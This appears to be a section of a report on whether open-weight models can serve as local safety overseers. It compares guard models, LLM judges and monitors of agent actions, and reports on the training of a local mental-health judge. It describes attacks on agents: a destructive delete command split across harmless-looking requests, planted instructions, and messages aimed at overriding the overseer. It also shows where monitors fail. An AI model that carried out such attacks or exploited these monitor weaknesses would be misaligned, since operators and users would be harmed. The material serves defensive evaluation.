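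### Spotting harmful text

In early 2025, general-purpose models were clearly better at detecting harmful requests than products made for the purpose. For *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025), the French AI safety organisation CeSIA tested five such products, including Lakera Guard, LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard. Its benchmark, BELLS, was built from 990 plain requests, split equally between harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 disguised versions. CeSIA gave general-purpose models the same requests with a one-line instruction to classify each as harmful or benign.

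The BELLS score gives 25% of its weight to recall on plain harmful requests, 25% to recall on disguised harmful requests, and 50% to avoiding false alarms on plain harmless requests. A product therefore scores 50% if it blocks everything or nothing.

The general-purpose models beat all five products. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard caught none of the undisguised requests in some of the most dangerous categories, such as malware. Several products flagged a disguised request for a hot chocolate recipe, apparently because they reacted to the disguise rather than the content. No system caught more than 80% of harmful requests in every category. In a small trial with 100 requests, a vote among three general models raised the best detection rate from 90% to 94%.

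CeSIA did not set out to compare open models with closed ones, and its results don't divide that way. One of the general-purpose models it tested, DeepSeek V3, has open weights, while one of the specialised products, NVIDIA's NeMo, ran on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test also put Prompt Guard at a disadvantage by including plain requests, because Meta designed it to detect disguised attacks. CeSIA argues that a filter in real use has to handle both. Llama Guard, which CeSIA tested only on plain requests, also did worse than the general-purpose models.

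Newer open guard models have largely caught up with closed models. OpenAI compared gpt-oss-safeguard with its closed model gpt-5-thinking on two public datasets in *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). Wizwand's *Full-response Safety Guardrail Classification on XSTest (test)* lists June 2026 results for open guard models and two closed general models.

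| Test | Open guard models, F1 | Closed general models, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (October 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard, both sizes: 82.9% | gpt-5-thinking: 79.8% |
| ToxicChat (October 2025) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b: 79.9%; 120b: 79.3% | gpt-5-thinking: 81.0% |
| XSTest (June 2026) | WildGuard-7B: 94.7%; Qwen3Guard-8B: 92.3%; Llama Guard 4: 89.0% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 89.3%; GPT-5.5: 88.0% |

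The XSTest row is the weakest evidence. It comes from Wizwand, a site that compiles other people's results, and XSTest has only 450 requests, so a gap of two or three points could easily be chance. The benchmark has also been public since 2023, so guard developers have had plenty of time to tune their models to it, deliberately or not. Still, nothing in the table suggests that an operator needs a frontier model for this task.

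Open models that match closed ones can still be unreliable. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* compares 14 open models on 79,331 items covering violence, self-harm, harassment and similar content. A Qwen guard model with four billion parameters had the best recall, at 84%, but still missed about one harmful item in six. Its recall was higher than that of the larger Llama Guard (12 billion) and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion). To check for harmful text, a hospital could start with a guard model small enough to run on the same machine as its working model.

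Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is the broadest recent comparison of guard models, but it provides little evidence about frontier overseers. It reports recall, speed and the share of safe requests allowed, using 7,232 requests from XSTest, ToxicChat and WildGuardTest. The only closed system it covers is OpenAI's Moderation API, a narrow classifier, and it does not score how well the models judge answers or agents' actions.

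Its speed results also depend on the test setup. Artificial Analysis ran the open models on its own high-end GPUs and timed them on the same machine, one request at a time, while requests to the Moderation API had to travel to OpenAI and back. The difference is realistic for an operator with similar GPUs, but a hospital with an older card, or with fifty agents sending requests at once, would get slower answers from the open models.

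Artificial Analysis made the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, whose own guard models are among those tested. One of them, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), is a small model built on Google's Gemma 3. Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently, and it publishes its prompts, so others can check the setup. The partnership is still a reason to want a second test before choosing an NVIDIA model based on this comparison.

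### Applying the operator's own policy

A hospital's definition of an unsafe letter differs from the one a model learns in training. Letters from a psychiatric ward routinely discuss self-harm, and the overseer should let them through, but it should stop an ordinary-looking letter addressed to a clinic the hospital has not approved.

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-safeguard to check text against a policy that the operator writes in ordinary language, with definitions and examples. The software gives the model the policy as its standing instructions and the text to check as a user message. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. If the hospital approves another clinic, it edits the policy, and the next verdict can reflect the change without retraining. Mozilla.ai's software for running the model treats an answer with no readable verdict as a violation.

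In OpenAI's test, the model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model answered correctly for every policy.

| Model | Weights | Right on every policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI uses internally | Closed | 52.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Open | 46.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open | 43.6% |
| gpt-5-thinking | Closed | 43.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 32.5% |
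| gpt-oss-20b | Open | 32.1% |

The scores are low mainly because of this all-or-nothing rule. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, but suppose there were ten, and a model judged each one correctly 93% of the time, independently of the others. It would get all ten right on 48% of items (0.93¹⁰). At 92% per policy, it would score 43%. So the three-point lead of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b over gpt-5-thinking could come from a difference of less than one point on each policy. The scores also count both misses and false alarms as errors, so an operator can't calculate recall from them.

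On this evidence, the open guard model was level with or slightly ahead of the closed frontier model, gpt-5-thinking, but there are two reasons not to rely on that result. First, OpenAI wrote the policies, chose the correct labels and had trained gpt-oss-safeguard on similar work, so the model might do less well with a hospital's policy. Second, gpt-5-thinking dates from August 2025, several generations before GPT-6.2 Astra, and no published test seems to repeat the comparison with a newer closed model.

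A different experiment suggests that the policy has very little effect on many models' verdicts. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 open and closed judges on requests that people had labelled by topic and severity. The labels let the researchers rewrite the policy and know which verdicts should change. Under one version, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sex was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for help or neutral information.

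For each judge, they measured how many verdicts changed:

share changed = items with a different verdict under the new policy ÷ all items

On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, more than 15% of the verdicts should have changed, but on average about 5% did. Even if all those changes were correct, the judges applied the old standard to at least a tenth of the requests. They were also about as accurate without a policy as with the original one. An operator who tested an overseer only on a conventional policy could therefore get good results from a model that was ignoring the policy's text.

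The judges could follow instructions on subjects where their training had not biased them. When told to treat only ball sports as unsafe, most judges correctly classified more than 95% of a set of texts about sports and other subjects. Llama Guard and NVIDIA's guard model did much worse, probably because their developers had trained them heavily on one fixed list of hazards.

Alloula and colleagues found a partial remedy, which was to keep the rules but remove the word "safety" and ask the judges to sort requests into category 1 or category 2. The share of changed verdicts more than doubled. Under the policy on self-harm and sex, balanced accuracy on the multilingual requests rose from 57.5% to 68.1%, where guessing would give 50%. But when the judges assessed a chatbot's answers under the stricter policy, the neutral wording lowered balanced accuracy from 68.4% to 49.4%, so an operator should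 try both wordings on its own cases.

Having open weights did not determine which judges adapted. GPT-5.2 was among those that changed their verdicts most readily, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, also closed, was among those that changed them least readily. The judges had to answer without explaining themselves. They might have followed the policy more closely if they had reasoned through it first, but the experiment doesn't test that.

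Extra information helped more than a new policy did. Adding a short explanation of recent slang to 194 English requests raised average F1 by 0.06 and brought the open Llama 3.1 70B roughly level with GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Results again differed between judges, and the open Qwen3 did slightly worse with the explanations. A hospital could similarly give a local overseer a glossary of the hospital's abbreviations.

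The best judge also changed from one dataset or language to another. Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first in Korean but seventh in Japanese. Screening several models on the operator's own material is safer than taking the winner of a public ranking. One group did this with seven open judges for mental-health conversations.

On one public dataset, the vendor's content filtering kept Claude 4.5 Sonnet from giving a usable verdict on more than 10% of items, so Alloula and colleagues left it out of that test. Among open models, CeSIA had to drop the Llama chat models from BELLS because they failed to answer its question more than half the time.

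Text under review may also contain instructions aimed at the overseer. OpenAI tested whether a user's message could make gpt-oss-safeguard break a rule in its standing instructions. The 120b model followed the rule in 73% of cases and the 20b model in 51%. Each did so less often than the ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size. OpenAI ran the test in a chat setting, which it doesn't recommend for these models, so the rates may differ when they are used as checkers. These rates are low enough that operators should include such messages in their own tests.

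To test whether an overseer is applying the hospital's policy, the hospital could write 200 cases whose correct verdict depends on one of its rules, then run them with the rule, without it and with it reversed. If the verdicts barely change, the overseer is using its own standard, and the hospital should enforce that rule with ordinary software where possible.

### Judging an agent's action

Codex and Claude Code tie their users most tightly to a closed model for this task, so it matters most whether an open model can do it. The best direct evidence comes from an August 2026 paper by Zheng and colleagues. It compares GPT-5.4, which OpenAI used in an early version of Codex's auto-review, with open models of several sizes.

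In some of the tests, the overseer judges the complete record of a finished task. In two others, it judges the next proposed action before it runs, as a real safety layer does. Of these two, TS-Bench-Dojo appears to consist mostly of ordinary tasks with a planted instruction, and TS-Bench-Harm of tasks with an openly harmful aim. The table gives F1 scores.

| Overseer | Parameters | Finished records, average of three tests | TS-Bench-Dojo | TS-Bench-Harm |
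|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (closed) | Not public | 84.4% | 90.3% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 82.5% | 91.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | 63.3% | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 53.2% | 67.3% | 71.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 15.7% | 26.1% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 19.1% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

Qwen3.5-397B performed about as well as GPT-5.4. It scored one point higher on both tests of proposed actions and two points lower on finished records. Most of that deficit comes from one set of records, ATBench, where neither model did well and GPT-5.4 led by 69.8% to 64.0%.

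It's possible to estimate recall and false alarm rates for TS-Bench-Dojo from the published scores. Qwen3Guard caught no unsafe actions at all but was still right about 71% of the time, so roughly 29% of the items must be unsafe. For any other overseer, the unsafe actions it caught, as a share of all items, are:

share caught = share of wrong verdicts × F1 ÷ (2 × (1 − F1))

GPT-5.4 was wrong on 6.1% of items, which gives 28.4%, or nearly all of the unsafe ones.

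| Overseer | Estimated recall | Estimated false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 98% | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 61% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 17% | 4% |

The small models miss many attacks. If the example organisation used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as its only overseer, and 61% recall held for its 780 unsafe requests a month, about 300 would get through, compared with about 16 at 98% recall. Putting the small model in front of a frontier overseer would not reduce the 300.

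The two large models raise too many false alarms. A rate of 7% or 8% would wrongly block 5,000 to 5,700 of the organisation's safe requests a month, compared with about 640 at the 0.9% that OpenAI reports for Codex. The test items are probably harder than everyday work, but some of the difference may come from the policy and instructions that OpenAI developed for its reviewer. An operator that replaces a closed overseer with an equally capable open one still has to write and test its own instructions.

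False alarms also seem to explain why Llama Guard 3 unexpectedly beat GPT-5.4 on TS-Bench-Harm. If about half of those items are unsafe, GPT-5.4 caught nearly all of the unsafe ones but also blocked around 60% of the safe ones, and Qwen3.5-397B did much the same.

Guard models do well on openly harmful requests but fail when each message looks innocent and the danger lies in how the action relates to the user's request. Qwen3Guard caught nothing on TS-Bench-Dojo, even though it belongs to the same family as the guard model with the best recall on harmful text. *AgentDoG* (January 2026) reports the same pattern, with general-purpose models well ahead of existing guard models on agents' records. It suggests that general models follow the task description better, and that most guard developers trained their models on short conversations instead of long records full of tool calls.

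### How good are the closed models themselves?

Matching a closed model means less if the closed model also performs poorly. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) tested three closed overseers, and no open ones, on agents that operate a computer through its screen. Each overseer saw the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, such as a click, and had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. People had labelled the 324 actions using the same information.

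| Closed overseer | Correct label | Unsafe actions called unsafe | Allowed actions wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 79.9% | about 69% | about 4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 63.3% | about 74% | about 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.2% | 48% | about 30% |

The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published precision and F1. They slightly understate the protection, since an overseer that misclassifies an unsafe action as unrelated still stops it.

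The three overseers did worst on actions from tasks where the instruction was harmless but the computer held something the agent should leave alone. They labeled only 43% to 57% of these actions correctly. In one such task, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history, but the easy way to do this also deletes other browser history that should stay.

A better score on single actions did not lead to much protection. The agent finished 17 of 45 such tasks unsafely without an overseer, and 15 with Gemini 3 Pro Preview checking each action. The overseer made one unsafe run safe and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had gone well without it.

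The closed overseers in this test differ by up to 20 percentage points, far more than GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B differed in Zheng and colleagues' tests. The comparison is rough because the tests are not the same, but it suggests that an operator who picks a closed overseer by reputation could get a worse one than a carefully chosen open model.

### What the hospital could actually run

Qwen3.5-397B, the open model that matched GPT-5.4, is far too large for most local deployments. At one byte per parameter, its weights fill about 400 gigabytes of memory, so it would probably need several GPUs. Renting four at $2 an hour each, the price assumed earlier, would cost $5,760 a month before staff time, almost three times the $2,052 that the example organisation would pay for 72,000 reviews by Gemini 4 Neon. An operator might still pay it to keep patient records in the building, or to keep working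 during a suspension like Fable 5's.

The open models that fit on a single GPU are far behind closed ones. On TS-Bench-Dojo, Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 18 points lower than GPT-5.4 on F1 and an estimated 37 points lower on recall. Zheng and colleagues did not test any general-purpose models between 8 billion and 397 billion parameters as overseers, though models in that range would be the natural compromise.

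The gap may also have changed since then. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026 and GPT-5.4 in March, and both have stronger successors or rivals. Newer models include GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which are open, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are closed, but no published test seems to compare them as reviewers of the same actions. An operator choosing now would have to run that comparison itself, with its own policy and a few hundred of its own cases.

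## Can training make a local overseer good enough?

Training can close much of the gap between a local overseer and a closed model on a narrow task, and it can take little compute. In one well-documented case, a few hours of training on one GPU brought a local judge of mental-health conversations much closer to a standard built from three closed models. It is still unknown whether clinicians would agree with that judge. For agents' actions, trained local defences stop many attacks, but their success depends heavily on the kind of attack.

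The usual method is distillation, in which developers train a smaller model on the outputs of larger ones. An operator with a frontier overseer already has suitable outputs in the overseer's verdicts. If its contract allows, the operator can save each request with its verdict and train a local model to give the same verdicts.

### Three closed judges and a psychologist

In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) describe a local judge that their company, Keido Labs, made to check how chatbots treat vulnerable people. They started with 20 scripted ten-turn conversations in which the user first builds rapport and then, for example, mentions self-harm or becomes dependent on the chatbot. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each went through every script five times, producing 3,000 messages.

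Three closed models then scored all the messages under identical instructions. They rated each message from 0 to 5 on six qualities, including empathy, crisis handling, safe advice and healthy boundaries, and separately flagged whether the user was in crisis. The lab's psychologist rated 201 messages on the same scale, and the comparisons use 173 of them.

The closed judges disagreed widely about safety. The table gives the share of relevant messages that each one scored as a failure.

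| Type of failure | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis handled badly | 26.7% | 30.8% | 9.7% |
| Unhealthy boundaries | 28.6% | 19.5% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe advice | 4.1% | 15.3% | 1.5% |

An operator who switched its checker from Claude to Gemini would have reported about two-thirds fewer badly handled crises, although the chatbot had not changed.

The psychologist's ratings suggest that Gemini was too lenient. On average, it scored crisis handling 1.89 points higher than he did, though that figure is based on only about 11 messages. In the most serious example, a user is holding blades. The chatbot answers warmly but gives no emergency contacts and does not involve the parent who is present. Gemini gave the answer 5 out of 5 for both empathy and crisis handling, while the psychologist gave it 0 for empathy. Averaging the three judges would not have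 caught the problem, because their mean empathy score was above 4.

Keeman and Keeman also say Gemini favours its own model family, since it scored Google's messages 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. Most of that gap is probably general leniency, because Gemini scored about 0.70 points above the others across all 3,000 messages. Claude, which they call mildly self-critical, scored Anthropic's messages 0.12 points below the other judges. But it scored about 0.6 points below them overall, so it also favoured its own family relative to its usual scores.

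The judges agreed better on whether the user was in crisis, giving the same answer on 93% of messages. Each judge raised more false alarms than it missed crises, and Keeman and Keeman compare this flag to a smoke alarm that errs on the safe side. But the psychologist flagged only 12 messages, and each judge missed two or three of them.

Two of the three judges are their vendors' cheaper models, and all three have successors. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest closed models.

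### Six of seven open judges fail

Keeman and Keeman gave seven open models the same instructions. Three often failed to produce an answer the software could read. Llama 3.1 8B produced a readable answer for only 22% of messages, Mistral Nemo for 47% and Gemma 2 9B for 56%.

Three others wrote readable answers but scored nearly everything 4 or 5. Qwen3-14B caught about 2% of the failures, as measured by the closed judges' average score, and Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 caught none. In one conversation, the chatbot encouraged a user to come and talk whenever they liked and said they were never a burden. The closed judges gave the chatbot 0 or 1 for boundaries because it was cultivating dependence, but Qwen3-14B gave it 5.

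The exception was Gemma 4 26B, an open model from Google that uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters for each token. It used the whole scale and ranked messages much as the closed judges did, but on the messages the psychologist had rated, it caught only 31% of the failures those judges flagged.

### Disposition or capability?

Keeman and Keeman argue that the failing open models have the ability to judge but lack the right disposition. In their view, ordinary chat training makes a model agreeable, while vendors of leading models also train them to grade critically. Scoring even slightly too high can make a judge miss failures, because an answer fails only if it scores below a fixed threshold, which is 2.5 for crisis handling. A judge that gives a 3 to an answer that deserves a 2 would miss that failure.

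Two findings support this. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B behaved almost identically, so nearly doubling the size did not help. Training on fewer than 3,000 examples also more than doubled the share of failures that Gemma 4 caught, which would be surprising if the model had to learn the skill from scratch.

But the rest of the evidence fits a lack of ability at least as well. Half of the failing models could not reliably follow the answer format, which has little to do with generosity. A merely generous judge would still rank bad answers below good ones, but Qwen3-14B's ranking had almost no relation to the closed judges' ranking (a correlation of 0.01, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Giving nearly every answer a 4 or 5 may explain some of the low correlation.

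Results from two small Qwen models may also understate how much size matters. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a very large open model matched GPT-5.4, but small ones did not.

Correcting the remaining bias in the trained judge's scores raised its failure recall by only about one percentage point. If it had scored advice and boundaries exactly as the target does, recall would have risen from 49% to 96%. Most of its remaining errors therefore come from failing to tell good answers from bad ones.

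Keeman and Keeman trained only Gemma 4, the one model that could already tell good answers from bad, so their claim is plausible for that model but untested for the six that failed. The obvious test would be to give Qwen3-14B the same training.

### How to train the judge

The method has five steps:

1. Compare each closed judge with the psychologist, one quality at a time, and decide how far to trust it. For empathy, Claude gets 60% of the weight, GPT 25% and Gemini 15%. For crisis handling, Claude and GPT get 45% each and Gemini gets 10%.
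2. Allow for the psychologist's own leanings. He said that his medical background made him lenient about advice, so the weights make the standard stricter than he was on advice, and on boundaries too.
3. Combine the closed judges' scores into a corrected target. If GPT gives a message 4 for empathy, Claude 2 and Gemini 5, a plain average is 3.7. The weighted score is 0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 2.95, which rounds to 3.
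4. Write about 2,767 training examples. Each contains the judge's instructions, a conversation and the answer the judge should give, with the corrected scores and reasons that support them. Leave out the psychologist's 173 messages.
5. Train Gemma 4 on the examples with LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. This took 4.7 hours on one A100 GPU.

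The GPU time for one training run would cost about $9 at the $2 an hour assumed earlier. Having three closed models score 3,000 messages would cost about $257, at 2.85 cents per message for each model. The psychologist's time and the failed attempts probably cost far more.

Two attempts failed. The first caught more failures, but on nearly every message it stopped after the six scores and left out the crisis flag. Software that read a missing flag as "no crisis" would have missed crises without anyone noticing. Keeman and Keeman fixed this by moving the flag earlier in the answer.

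The second version flagged crises well but became indiscriminately harsh about advice and boundaries. Because failures are rare, the training set included each one three times. But 92% of the failures involved advice or boundaries, and repeating them raised the share of training examples with boundary failures from 17% to 36%. For the final version, Keeman and Keeman repeated only the rarer kinds of failure.

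The table shows agreement with the corrected target, where 1 is perfect, except for the row on failures caught.

| Measure | Untrained Gemma 4 | First version | Second version | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Crisis flag | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Advice | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundaries | 0.78 | Not reported | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Failures caught | 22% | 40% | 37% | 49% |

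An organisation that trains on its own overseer's verdicts could easily repeat the second version's mistake. Only about 1% of the example organisation's reviews end in a denial. If it trained on equal numbers of approvals and denials, denials would be about 50 times as common in the training data as in real work, and the local overseer might learn to deny far too often.

The frontier overseer's mistakes would enter the training set as well. It lets through about a tenth of unsafe requests, roughly 80 a month, and the local model would learn to treat them as safe. People would need to relabel at least the cases that later caused trouble.

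### How good is the finished judge?

The judge's best result is on the crisis flag. It catches 92% of the messages that the target marks as a crisis and flags 14% of all messages, compared with the target's 12%. That implies a false alarm rate of about 3%. It also flagged the conversation about the blades and scored the chatbot's crisis handling 2.5, while Gemini had given it a 5.

But the target comes from the closed judges, whose combined verdict caught 9 of the 12 crises that the psychologist identified. If the target is no better, a local judge that catches 92% of what the target catches would find about 69% of the crises he identified, plus any it caught that the target missed. With only 12 cases, the true figure could be much higher or lower.

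The judge is weaker at noticing bad answers. It missed 335 of the 652 failures the target marked, mostly on boundaries. Keeman and Keeman note that only 34 of the misses concerned crisis handling, about 5% of all failures. It is more useful to compare those 34 with crisis-handling failures alone. If the target marked 28% of its roughly 360 crisis messages as badly handled, close to the rates of its two main judges, there were about 100 such failures and the local judge missed about a third of them.

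Keeman and Keeman's figures don't show that their judge is more faithful than any single closed model, which they claim follows from how they built the target. The judge's overall agreement with the target is 0.75, higher than Gemini's 0.59 but lower than the roughly 0.82 that GPT and Claude reach. GPT and Claude have an advantage because their scores make up most of the target, so the comparison can't settle which judge is best.

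A study with ratings from several clinicians could settle the question, and Keeman and Keeman say one is under way. So far their ratings come from one psychologist, who also helped design the scoring system. They report the gains over all 3,000 messages, which seem to include the ones used for training, and every message comes from the same 20 scripts. The judge is also their own product, although they paid for the study themselves and report its weaknesses.

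A target made by weighting closed judges' scores also contains any error that all the judges share. For the blades conversation, the three judges' lowest empathy score was 4, so no weighting could bring the target close to the psychologist's 0. Correcting that would take training on people's ratings.

The result is still practical for a hospital. The model takes up about 27 gigabytes and runs on a Mac with 48 gigabytes of memory or on a PC with a 16-gigabyte graphics card and enough ordinary memory. Shrinking it further is risky, because a version compressed to about four bits per parameter broke off partway through about 16% of its answers. At eight bits, 99.7% of answers were readable.

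### Training a defence for agents' actions

An agent's overseer may have to connect a tool call with something that happened many steps earlier, whereas a judge of conversations reads one chatbot answer in context. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Reassembling Distributed Risk*, studied attacks that exploit this. In one, each of the user's requests looks harmless. The user first asks for a small program that returns the text of a delete command, then for another that returns the location of the whole disk, and finally asks the agent to join the two results and run them.

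Two local defences were trained on the same 55 file-handling tasks and then tested. One of them, MAGE, is an overseer in this report's sense. A separate model with 4 billion parameters keeps notes on anything relevant to safety and checks each action before it runs.

Dai and colleagues' ReDiR instead changes the working model's behaviour. Before each action, an added component reads the whole record and condenses it into eight sets of numbers, which the working model receives along with the text. These numbers steer the model towards stopping when the record as a whole shows something harmful. ReDiR requires access to the model's internals, so an operator can add it only to an open-weight model.

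The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The first three rows cover attacks of the same type as in training, but with tools that neither defence had trained on, such as databases and online shops. The last three rows come from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

| Attack | Working model | No defence | MAGE | ReDiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
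| Split across requests, new tools | Qwen3.5-9B | 59.0% | 25.4% | 6.1% |
| Split across requests, new tools | Ministral-3-8B | 41.0% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Split across requests, new tools | Gemma-4-E4B | 63.4% | 33.6% | 6.8% |
| Planted instructions | Qwen3.5-9B | 20.7% | 1.2% | 13.1% |
| Planted instructions | Ministral-3-8B | 17.1% | 1.1% | 11.8% |
| Planted instructions | Gemma-4-E4B | 4.1% | 0.5% | 3.5% |

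ReDiR carried over very well to new tools but only slightly to a new kind of attack. With Qwen3.5-9B, it stopped about nine in ten of the split attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about a third of the planted instructions.

MAGE had the opposite strength, partly because it was more cautious. On AgentDojo, Qwen3.5-9B completed 83.5% of ordinary tasks with neither method, 69.1% with MAGE and 88.7% with ReDiR. Of 50 separate harmless tasks, MAGE wrongly refused five, all involving tools absent from its training. ReDiR refused none, though with so few tasks its true rate could still be about 6%. Dai and colleagues trained the version of MAGE that they compared against their own method, and MAGE's developers might have got better results from it.

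Neither defence fully replaces a frontier overseer. ReDiR gives no verdict that an operator could log, and a model that checks itself provides no independent check. MAGE gives a verdict, but it let through between a third and just over half of the split attacks that would have worked without it. Using both might protect against more attacks, but nobody seems to have tested this.

### Testing on harms that were not in the training set

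The AgentDojo results show that an operator should test a trained overseer on kinds of harm that were not in its training data. Testing ReDiR only on new examples of the kinds of attack it was trained on would have made it look like an almost complete safeguard. The aipsy-judge results don't include even a test on new examples, because the same scripts recur throughout the set of messages.

A hospital could run such a test with fictional letters that have the wrong recipient, rely on an expired consent or include another patient's results. It could train the overseer on two of these kinds of problem and test it on the third, repeating this until each kind has been left out once. If recall is 95% on the familiar kinds and 40% on the missing one, the 40% is a better guide to how the overseer will handle a problem nobody thought to include. The final version can then be trained on all three.

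### Does the teacher have to be a closed model?

A stronger teacher model doesn't always produce a better student. To train ReDiR, Dai and colleagues first gave a teacher model each harmful task openly, in one piece, and recorded how it declined. They then trained the added component to give the same response when the task arrived in harmless-looking parts. They tried four open teachers for a working model based on Qwen3.5-9B, with 30 harmful tasks for each.

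| Teacher | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, the working model itself | 0 of 30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model from the same family | 1 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4 of 30 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 11 of 30 |

The difference between the two Qwen teachers could easily be chance, but the gap between them and Kimi-K2.5 is too large to be chance. Dai and colleagues suggest that a model learns most easily from responses close to what it would write itself. This closeness may matter less for an overseer that only has to answer "allow" or "block". The study included no closed teachers, so it doesn't show that an open teacher would beat a closed one.

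The small teacher was useful because it saw the problem in an easier form, and operators can copy that idea. When the hospital's staff write a fictional letter to the wrong Dr Weber, they know that the correct verdict is "block". The overseer can train on the full record with that verdict attached, so no larger model has to supply the answer. An operator that isn't allowed to share real patients' letters also avoids sending them to a closed teacher. However, the cases would cover only mistakes that the staff had thought of.

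### What the vendors' terms allow

An operator that wants to train a local overseer on its frontier overseer's outputs needs to check the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as posted in late November 2026, bar customers from using the company's services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" without its approval. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on using the services "to train or develop AI models without our written permission".

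It is unclear whether a hospital's private overseer competes with Claude. The hospital would not sell the overseer, but would use it to replace a service it now buys from Anthropic. Written permission would remove the doubt. Anthropic may suspend customers who break this rule, so a hospital that trained a backup overseer without permission could lose its main one before the backup was ready.

OpenAI's terms are more permissive. The May 2025 version of its services agreement bars customers from using outputs to develop competing models, but makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data". An overseer that sorts requests into "allow" and "block" seems to qualify. The exception applies only if the customer doesn't distribute the model or offer it commercially. A hospital could therefore train an overseer for its own use, but the exception wouldn't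 cover sharing it with other hospitals or publishing it, as Keido Labs did with its judge.

The March 2026 version of Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* bars customers from developing models that compete with Google's services and from trying to replicate any part of them. This raises the same doubt as with Anthropic.

So far, vendors have publicly complained about copying on a much larger scale. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says it has identified thousands of fraudulent accounts* reports that Anthropic accused other AI developers of using over 24,000 fake accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, thousands of times the number of aipsy-judge training examples. But the terms set no minimum, so a small project still needs permission if it falls under the ban.

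### When the task changes

Once trained, a local overseer runs without any closed model. But an operator that used a closed model to teach it will probably want that model again when the overseer has to learn something new. For example, if the hospital starts sending a new type of letter, someone has to supply correct verdicts for it.

The teacher may be retired before the overseer needs retraining. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the most weight in the aipsy-judge target for empathy, could be retired as early as February 2027. A successor may score differently, so the operator would have to recalculate the weights from new human ratings. Saving the old requests, scores and ratings lets the operator retrain on the original material and check that a new version still performs well on it, though it doesn't replace the teacher.

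Alloula and colleagues' experiment with guard models suggests that training can also make an overseer worse at following new instructions. An operator whose policy changes every month may do better to use a model that reads the policy each time, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, and to train only on rules that rarely change.

Users who download someone else's trained judge depend on its developer instead, because the judge is hard to adapt without the training materials. Keido Labs has released aipsy-judge under a licence that lets anyone run and modify it, but keeps the training logs and intermediate files private and doesn't promise to publish the scripts. A clinic can run the judge for as long as it likes, but to adapt it to teenagers or another language, it would have to rebuild much of the training process, find its own psychologist and collect new ratings.
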